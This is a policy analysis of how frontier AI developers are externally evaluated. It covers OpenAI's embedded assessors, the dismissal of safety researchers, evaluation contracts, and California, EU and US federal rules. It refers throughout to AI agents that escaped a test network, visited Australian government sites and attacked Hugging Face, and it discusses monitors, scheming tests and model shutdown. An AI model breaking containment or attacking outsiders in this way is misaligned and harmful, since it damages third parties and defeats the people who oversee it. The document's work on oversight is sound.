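Both were short jobs by very small teams. In September Amodei promised a larger arrangement, in which a review team would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's contract with Accenture does not by itself show how much the consultants can see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed Amodei by promising "employee-like access".

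### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The table combines the four organisations' announcements with OpenAI's terms as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones report them. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model pursues what its developers intend.

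| Assessor | Task | Access and its limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people work for four months on whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models, training records and approved staff. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility | Two reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
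| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | "Agreed" access, with a narrower scope than METR proposed in October | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand | Findings for the company and the public, after redaction |
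| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, to find faults and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Chiefly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's task is different in kind from the rest. A firm that helps debug a model during training is close to being a supplier, even if it works to the highest standards, and would be poorly placed to certify the same model afterwards.

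Apollo's arrangement is the most ambitious of the four. It will examine four claims in turn: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, which seems fair.

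Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

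OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list, and they have a procedure for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Some of the restrictions are easier to defend than others. Sensitive sites ordinarily vet individuals, and each international nuclear inspector needs the host state's consent. Charnock and colleagues, who favour broad access, concede that message channels mix safety matters with personal information and company strategy. But OpenAI's failures in the summer were partly failures of communication between its teams, and an outsider would look for those in internal messages. A workable compromise would open the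 channels of the safety, security and incident teams to evaluators and leave the rest closed.

The list of approved contacts is harder to justify. An employee is unlikely to volunteer bad news about a manager's decision once company representatives have joined the conversation, and permission to request other names helps only an assessor who already knows whom to ask for.

The critics are right that assessors are getting less than the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI itself says they receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. The blogger thezvi agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise.

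### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also need employees to feel free to speak to them. On 8 October three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further than that. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a "significant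 breach of trust".

The researchers reject this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the dismissals "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns.

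Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for leaving out details, so its silence is weak evidence for either side.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to drop METR. It did not, and METR was among the four that signed in November. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its Safety and Security Committee. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, a risk that exists whether or not the dismissals were justified. Staff who see a colleague fired over contacts with an evaluator, without knowing which contacts were the problem, will reasonably say less to evaluators.

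The one merit of the list of approved contacts is that the people on it know they may talk to assessors. It discourages everyone else from talking at all. The company would protect the people on the list better if it also told them in writing what they may share, and if someone outside their line of management had to agree before it punished them for a conversation with an assessor.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

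Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should answer before an embedded assessment begins. The first is what to examine, and they would start with how the developer monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four agreements focus on alignment and monitoring and give less attention to the restrictions on agents, though those restrictions were what failed in July.

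They recommend that evaluators see whatever the developer's staff would see in a comparable job, and that the developer explain any refusal. This is a sensible default because evaluators do not have to justify each request. It also limits access in a way that developers can accept. An engineer who studies monitoring does not usually see the company's finances, so an evaluator doing similar work would not either.

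What evaluators can see also depends on how long an assessment lasts and when it takes place. A fixed period is easy to plan but may end just as evaluators find something interesting. If assessments happen only when the developer wants them, they will tend to happen when it expects good results. Unannounced visits reduce staging, but a company may struggle to arrange safe access at short notice. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with closer investigation after an incident or a major change. They would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap where evaluators are scarce, which is probably the case for most developers now. They also suggest that off-site colleagues review a permanent team's findings, in case the team has grown too close to the developer.

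The fifth question covers the contract's other terms. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits over honest testing within the agreed scope, and developers need rules on devices, notes and copies. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to take no payment that depends on the findings. The answers to the last two questions, on publication and escalation, determine whether anyone outside the developer benefits from what the evaluator learns.

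### Who controls the report

An evaluator might publish nothing, only a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. They would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive material, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the cuts affect its conclusions.

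For METR and Redwood's investigation in the summer, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. It could in principle have cut the report to little more than that description. METR and Redwood did publish their methods, evidence and limitations, but only because OpenAI did not use its right to prevent this. By November, Apollo had secured better terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge.

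Apollo also agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no access to the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

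The rule has a decent purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to withdraw. Readers would soon learn to assume the worst if OpenAI refused only when the truth was embarrassing, but it can also refuse for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. The more often it has such reasons, the less readers can infer from a refusal. A neutral person with access to the logs could settle these questions better than the company can.

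Companies can also control a report through its timing. In September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles is to allow time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. But the delay needs an end date, or a company can postpone a report by not fixing the fault.

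Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings are published. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would then mainly see reports from assessments that went well, so they could not treat a favourable report as typical.

### Whom the evaluator may warn

Publishing every three months is too slow when an agent is already attacking someone. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for urgent or unresolved findings: no formal procedure, a named senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, and a government authority. They recommend starting with the named employee and going to the board if the response is inadequate. Escalation to government comes later in their plan, for serious cases where the internal routes have failed.

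METR's report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure. Anthropic acted quickly anyway, which shows that a willing developer can do so without one. A formal procedure might have helped at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator who saw the 27 June alert and had a duty to tell a named executive could have gone past the on-call staff to someone with the authority to stop the run. This assumes that the evaluator would have recognised the danger, which is far from certain.

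The order of these steps suits a slow problem such as weak monitoring better than an emergency. Going through the safety chief, then the board and then the government could take weeks, and a board has its own reasons to keep bad news inside the company. Charnock and colleagues do not specify how serious a finding must be to move up a step. Without an agreed threshold, an evaluator who wants to be invited back will be tempted to wait before taking a finding further.

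None of the four arrangements provides for warning the victim, either. If an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement had noticed OpenAI's agents on Australian government websites in June, the contract might have forbidden it to tell the Australians. An agreement should let an evaluator notify the regulator immediately when an agent is acting against outsiders, and let the regulator pass on the warning. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve whistleblowing rights, but a legal right to speak out at personal risk is a poor substitute for a designated contact and a duty to report to it.

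### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Evaluators on site will learn trade secrets, sometimes by overhearing them. Some of this is know-how that redaction cannot remove from memory, and an evaluator who later joins a rival takes it along. Details of how a company confines its agents would also help an attacker, or conceivably an agent that obtained them.

Legal risk also deters developers from inviting outside assessment. A court may order a company or its evaluator to hand over an assessment's findings, as an American federal court did when it ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that agrees to one creates records that can be used against it, while a rival that refuses has no findings to disclose. Assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security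 staff, and testing live systems can set off false alarms or interrupt work.

Security is often a reason to embed evaluators. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and attackers can steal them. An evaluator on site can use a company laptop in a locked room and leave all copies behind. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with a long enough ban on joining competitors, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a rival. Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing one such incident could save enough to pay for a good deal of staff time.

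Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control what information leaves the company. It is a weaker reason to control what an evaluator may see inside it, and an even weaker reason to choose which employees may speak. The legal objection is the most persuasive of the three, but it supports making assessments compulsory, since only then would a careful company and its secretive rival bear the same risk.

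### Can a contract solve the problem?

In embedded assessments today, the developer writes much of the contract that governs the assessor's access to information. Brundage and colleagues found in January that such contracts were written case by case and seldom made public, and that developers could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Apollo and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has since described their conditions publicly, which is a clear improvement, but OpenAI still agreed on different terms with each assessor.

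A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of scope matters. A developer has ten internal systems, and there is an even chance that one of them has a serious flaw. An evaluator has time to examine three and will find the flaw if it is in one of them. If the evaluator picks the three at random and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 to about 41 percent. If the developer knows where the flaw is and steers the evaluator to other systems, the chance remains 50 percent after a clean report. An evaluator who could examine all ten would learn whether there was a flaw.

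If the developer doesn't know about the flaw either, its choice of three systems may be no worse than a random one, and the clean report is again some evidence that the flaw is absent. This is roughly what happened in METR's work at Anthropic, where the employee found faults the company hadn't known about. So a contract on the developer's terms can work well when neither side knows about the flaws and both want to find them, but it fails when the developer has something to hide. A reader of the report usually cannot tell which situation applies.

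Evaluators could strengthen their position by negotiating together. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. With a standard contract, each small nonprofit would no longer have to bargain alone with a company many times its size. If developers and regulators joined the talks, the terms would benefit from detailed knowledge of the systems, and the parties could revise them every few months as the technology changed. But a developer that disliked the terms could refuse to sign, so they would tend towards what the most reluctant developer would accept.

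A statutory right of access applies to reluctant developers too. A legislature could entitle a qualified evaluator to see whatever an employee in a comparable job sees, require written reasons for any refusal, and have the regulator rule on disputes. It could also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions. But statutes change slowly and cannot list every system worth examining. A law that named particular kinds of record would soon be out of date, and a developer that wanted to do the minimum could hand over only those records. A broad right avoids these problems, but the regulator then needs staff who can judge whether a disputed log is relevant.

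A statute could set evaluators' right of access and leave a working group of developers and evaluators to negotiate the technical details, such as how to provide checkpoints safely or how long to keep notes. The group would have no power to narrow the right. The regulator would have to settle disputes within days, because in a six-week pilot like Transluce's, a month's argument over one set of logs would use up most of the assessment.

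## How do current laws and agreements divide the duties?

California's legislature has passed more AI bills than any other state's. SB 53 is in force. SB 813 and AB 1405 are also law, but the state has yet to set up most of what they call for. Evaluators have no statutory right of access in California, although a November 2026 state report advises the legislature to create one.

### SB 53 and the developer's own promises

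SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and apply a framework for managing catastrophic risk, assess those risks, and publish transparency reports. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of the risk from models used inside the company. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, and the public records act does not cover the incident reports or internal risk assessments. Other evaluators therefore have no right to read a report that might warn them.

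Under SB 53 the developer sets its own standard, runs the tests, decides whether to hire an outsider and judges whether the risk is acceptable. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed this to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

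A developer also chooses how precise its promises are. Suppose one company promises in its framework to stop any test within an hour of an agent's escape, and another promises a "timely" response. If both take three hours to stop the test, the first has broken its framework, while the second can argue that it hasn't. The law can thus punish the company that made the clearer promise, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

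SB 53's rule on incidents is also narrow. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report it to the state unless the deception clause applied.

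A broader definition might not have helped much by itself, because developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The 15-day deadline after the 27 June alert would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. The 48-hour deadline that the November report recommends would have fallen on 29 June.

### How California investigated OpenAI

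In November, California sued OpenAI in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour and alleged* calls the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The state relied mainly on older consumer protection and public nuisance laws. These apply to any business, so the Attorney General did not have to show that an incident met SB 53's definition. But a court must decide whether nuisance law covers a failed experiment in a laboratory, and that may take years.

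The suit also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer from outside. The Attorney General's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told NPR that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

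No court has decided whose account is right. To subpoena records, somebody must already suspect they exist, and the company can dispute how much it has to produce. An inspector with a standing right to read incident logs would not need to guess what to ask for, but SB 53 does not create one.

### Registered auditors and no required audit

SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, set rules for the people who check AI companies. Under AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency will keep a public registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it. Under SB 813, the same agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

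*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) expressly does not require anyone to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. It offers a modest incentive instead. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The definition of a covered audit is narrow: an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 referred instead to whether the AI system or model itself met minimum safety requirements. On a natural reading, a firm that reviews how a developer follows its SB 53 framework must register, but a laboratory that only tests whether a model can design a pathogen may not have to, even though that work needs the most expertise.

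AB 1405's independence rules cover some of the conflicts that arise when a developer chooses its evaluator. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not assess its own work, so a firm could not design a developer's safeguards and then certify them. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a company for twelve months after auditing it, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they can start job talks as soon as it ends.

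Both laws let the developer pay the organization that checks it. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge reasonable market rates if neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This prevents a developer from paying for a favorable report, but the IVO still has a reason to please the developer in the hope of repeat business. Random assignment of auditors helped to remove that incentive in Gujarat.

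The auditor must report the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies, and state whether the company followed its own safety protocols. The auditor must also list material gaps in the evidence or access it had, so if a developer keeps it out of the incident logs, it has to record the refusal. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report only to the company it audited. The IVOs' annual reports to the state cover their methods, funding and governance, but don't have to include what they found about any model.

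If a registered California auditor discovers, a week before release, that a model can break into a hospital's network, the developer is the only party these laws require it to tell. The developer may ignore the report unless doing so breaches its own framework. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that their own firm is breaking auditing rules, but not those who report that the developer's model is dangerous.

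Discipline is better organised. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. For licensed accountants, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead, under its own rules. This avoids holding accountants to two sets of standards, but a board used to financial statements would have to judge whether an audit of AI controls was competent.

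California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, requires the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. It does not change the ban on unregistered auditors, which begins in January 2029. Between the registry deadline and the ban, a developer could choose either a registered auditor, who has accepted the new rules, or an unregistered one, who hasn't.

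### The joint commission that SB 813 lost

The first AI version of SB 813 would have concentrated oversight functions in private bodies. The Attorney General would have designated these "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have set requirements for AI models, certified those that met them and decertified those that didn't. Certification would have given a developer an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption, which a plaintiff could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care.

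The same body would have written the standard, applied it and granted something close to legal immunity. If developers could choose among several such bodies, each body would also have had a reason to attract them with lenient terms. The Attorney General was to approve each body's plan and could set conflict-of-interest rules, but would have had to keep the bodies from competing on leniency.

By June 2026 the bill contained a public commission instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists the commission's seven members: two from AI businesses, one large and one small, an academic expert on AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, the president of the Board of Accountancy, and the Attorney General. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law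 and stricter ones for systems that went well beyond compliance. It was a joint oversight body in the full sense, because company representatives and public officials would have decided together, but it would have had no power over individual releases.

Under California's enacted law, the Government Operations Agency, rather than a commission, decides the criteria for IVOs. It does so after consulting working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This keeps the exchange of knowledge that a joint body offers while leaving the decision to one agency that can be held accountable for it.

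It also lost the safety standards for AI systems that the commission would have written. The agency mostly writes standards for the people who assess those systems. AB 1405 directs auditors to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Where none exist, auditors will probably fall back on the developer's own framework.

### What the November report would change

The executive order also called for advice on amending these laws. The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and completed *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* by the deadline of 16 November. Nothing in it is binding until the legislature acts.

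The order had raised the idea of verifying developers' safety documents against standards that an IVO considered adequate. The report instead gives the state the job of setting standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to follow the state's baseline standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures. This split is sensible because officials can answer for how much risk to accept while specialists revise the tests as models change.

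The IVOs would have enough access to do their work and would send unredacted findings to state regulators, according to UA.News. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or competence. The report recommends only that the state consider letting officials assign evaluators, so a legislature could adopt the rest of the plan without that step. Auditors would then still be under pressure to keep the labs willing to work with them. Rif Saurous of METR described this "soft pressure" at a state Senate hearing, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post.

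A less well designed funding proposal would pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. With a 10 percent surcharge, a developer would pay an extra $500,000 for a $5 million audit but only $100,000 for a $1 million audit, so the state would be taxing developers more for more thorough audits. A levy on developers' capital spending, which Koivula and Tlaie proposed for their fund, avoids this problem because a longer audit wouldn't increase it.

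The emergency power, which has received the most attention, would let state officials order a model halted immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could seek an injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down. They can shut down models on their own servers, but not copies of a model whose weights they have published.

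This power suits a crisis that somebody has already recognised. The alert that OpenAI's responders had on 27 June fell well short of compelling evidence, and they took it for part of a normal test. Binding standards for test environments, checked by an IVO, would have been more likely to prevent what followed.

State law also defines a catastrophe as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage by certain means, such as a cyberattack. If the emergency power used that definition, a model likely to disable one hospital and kill ten patients might not meet it. The state would then have the evaluator's unredacted finding but no emergency power to act on it. It could enforce its baseline standards only if the legislature gave some authority the power to do so quickly.

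After each shutdown order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance. A serious incident that ended without an order would not trigger this investigation, although investigators may learn just as much from it. And if the office had advised on the order, it would be reviewing its own judgement. A separate investigator with authority to open a case after any reportable incident would solve both problems.

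The report's proposals would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their own research. They would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could cover evaluators who work inside a company under contract, depending on how the legislature defined a contractor. The state's Governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

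### Illinois and the proposals for a federal law

Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires covered developers to have an annual independent audit, a requirement that California removed from SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts Illinois and New York among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

The value of an annual audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, a company that faithfully follows a weak framework will get a clean report. The auditor can usefully establish that the company did what it said it would, but nobody has judged whether that was enough. Annual audits can also miss what happens between visits. An auditor who visited every January would have left OpenAI four months before the first warning signs and returned six months after the attack.

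Anthropic's proposal for legislation, published in June 2026, addresses the benchmark by requiring the evaluator to state any disagreement publicly. According to the Assembly committee, developers would have to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, then publish a review of the report's rigour, redactions and overall assessment of risk. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

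These terms are better than those OpenAI's assessors obtained five months later. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, and the passage on evaluation does not oblige anyone to act on a bad review. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei did call for government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew what standards to test against and that government and industry should work this out by trial, but it now thinks the risks have arrived.

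Members of Congress are also considering a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters. These audits would be directly relevant to the summer's failures, which involved open connections and weak isolation, but less useful for determining whether a model deceives its developer.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives one authority, the European Commission, much stronger powers over frontier models than any American regulator has. Through its AI Office, the Commission supervises general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable systems. It can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts. It can also call on a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3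 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $400,000 in the earlier calculation for California's suit.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert". Under the Act, the Commission "may" then use its powers, so it can also do nothing. The duties are clearly divided, with the panel responsible for warning and the Commission for deciding, but requiring the Commission to reply in writing by a deadline would make it easier to hold it to account for inaction.

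The Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from developers and others. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did when the Code appeared in July 2025, must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. Besides testing their models themselves, signatories must bring in qualified independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched early and publicly but found no qualified evaluator.

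The search exception is reasonable while there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world. But a reluctant developer could use it to avoid hiring one, since offering a low fee or unattractive access terms would make a search more likely to fail. The developer chooses and pays the evaluator, defines the level of risk it will accept, and decides whether its model stays within that level. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model but doesn't need approval before release.

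The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These deadlines are stricter than California's current rule. But the Act focuses on models that reach the market and exempts research and testing before then. It may not cover a prototype that a company never meant to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's law covers more of what happens inside the laboratory, because it requires developers to assess the risks of internal use.

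There is little enforcement history to judge. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026, after the summer's attacks. The Act's text assigns the functions well, but the AI Office has yet to show whether it will overrule a large developer that considers its own model safe.

### The White House Accord and federal testing

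Most federal arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It relies on each company's internal controls, a committee of its board, and an external auditor. NPR describes the accord as nonbinding.

The controls and the board committee are both part of the developer, which also hires the auditor. If the auditor finds that the controls don't work, it can tell the committee, whose members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The accord gives no official the power to make the developer fix the problem. A company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment and perhaps the President's displeasure, though whether that displeasure is a serious threat depends on the President.

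A White House meeting on 3 December reportedly set deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. If those dates hold, companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards define what auditors must check. A developer might pick a firm that suits its own idea of what the standards should be, and the chosen firms would have an interest in standards they can already meet.

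The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, probably has more technical skill than most auditors. But it tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that objects to its findings can release the model anyway. Other federal powers are enforceable but poorly suited to overseeing frontier AI. Export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June, although Congress wrote those controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company that deceives its customers, but usually after the deception has occurred.

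### Who owns each function

The table compares California's enacted law with the November recommendations, the EU's rules and the federal arrangements. "No owner" means no one has a specific duty or power to perform the function.

| Function | California: enacted law | California: recommendation only | EU: AI Act and voluntary Code | US federal: voluntary arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The developer, in its own framework | The state | EU law sets the duties, and the developer sets its risk limits | The developers, until minimum standards exist |
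| Choosing and paying the evaluator | The developer, if it wants one | The developer pays, and officials might choose | The developer, except when the AI Office appoints experts | The developer |
| Granting access | The developer, with no duty to outside evaluators | The developer, under a legal duty | The developer, under a legal duty when the AI Office asks | The developer |
| Testing | The developer | Licensed IVOs | The developer and external evaluators, with exceptions | The developer, and CAISSI by agreement |
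| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | The developer | The state through its standards, but no owner for approving each release | The developer first, then the AI Office if it intervenes | The developer |
| Ordering a stop or penalty | The Attorney General seeks penalties in court, but no owner for an emergency stop | State officials, subject to court review | The European Commission | No owner under the accord |
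| Investigating incidents | The Attorney General, where the law may have been broken | The Office of Emergency Services after a shutdown, but no owner for other incidents | The AI Office, within its supervisory powers | No owner under the accord |

All of these regimes divide accountability rather than letting developers, evaluators and a regulator vote together. But California's enacted law and the federal accord assign most functions to the developer, which makes it easy to name who is responsible for each one.

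The California recommendations come closest to the full divided design, but they do not make anyone responsible for containing a test. Neglect of containment did most of the damage in the summer. The state could add containment to the baseline standards by requiring whoever operates a test network to have someone else confirm that the network is closed before an agent runs. The EU's Code sets security requirements for signatories, but a contractor such as Irregular has not signed it and is not the model's developer.

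### The case for voluntary and light rules

Ziosi makes a serious case for starting with rules like SB 53. AI changes so fast that a government may lock in the wrong policy if it acts early and leave people exposed if it waits. Ziosi therefore proposes letting developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Government bodies would then check the claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

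Events in the summer of 2026 support part of this argument. For years the debate was about testing models before release, and a detailed statute written in 2024 would probably have focused on those tests. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside an evaluation. A developer that can revise its own framework can add rules for test networks within weeks, while a legislature that had specified the wrong tests would need to pass a new bill.

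Voluntary agreements can also move faster than statutes. The companies signed the White House Accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, whereas California's ban on unregistered auditors will take effect more than two years after its passage. Anthropic let METR attack its monitoring system, though no law required it to, and learned of weaknesses its staff had missed. A developer that expected every finding to reach a regulator might have allowed a narrower test.

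But light rules are supposed to generate evidence, and they have done this poorly. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Reuters also reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. OpenAI responded on 16 September with a good policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain, but it can withdraw that policy at any time.

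SB 53 is also weak on the verification half of "trust but verify," as ARI pointed out before the incidents. Ziosi accepts that the law should not be the last word, and that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. So the disagreement with the November report is partly about timing, and the incidents have made waiting harder to defend.

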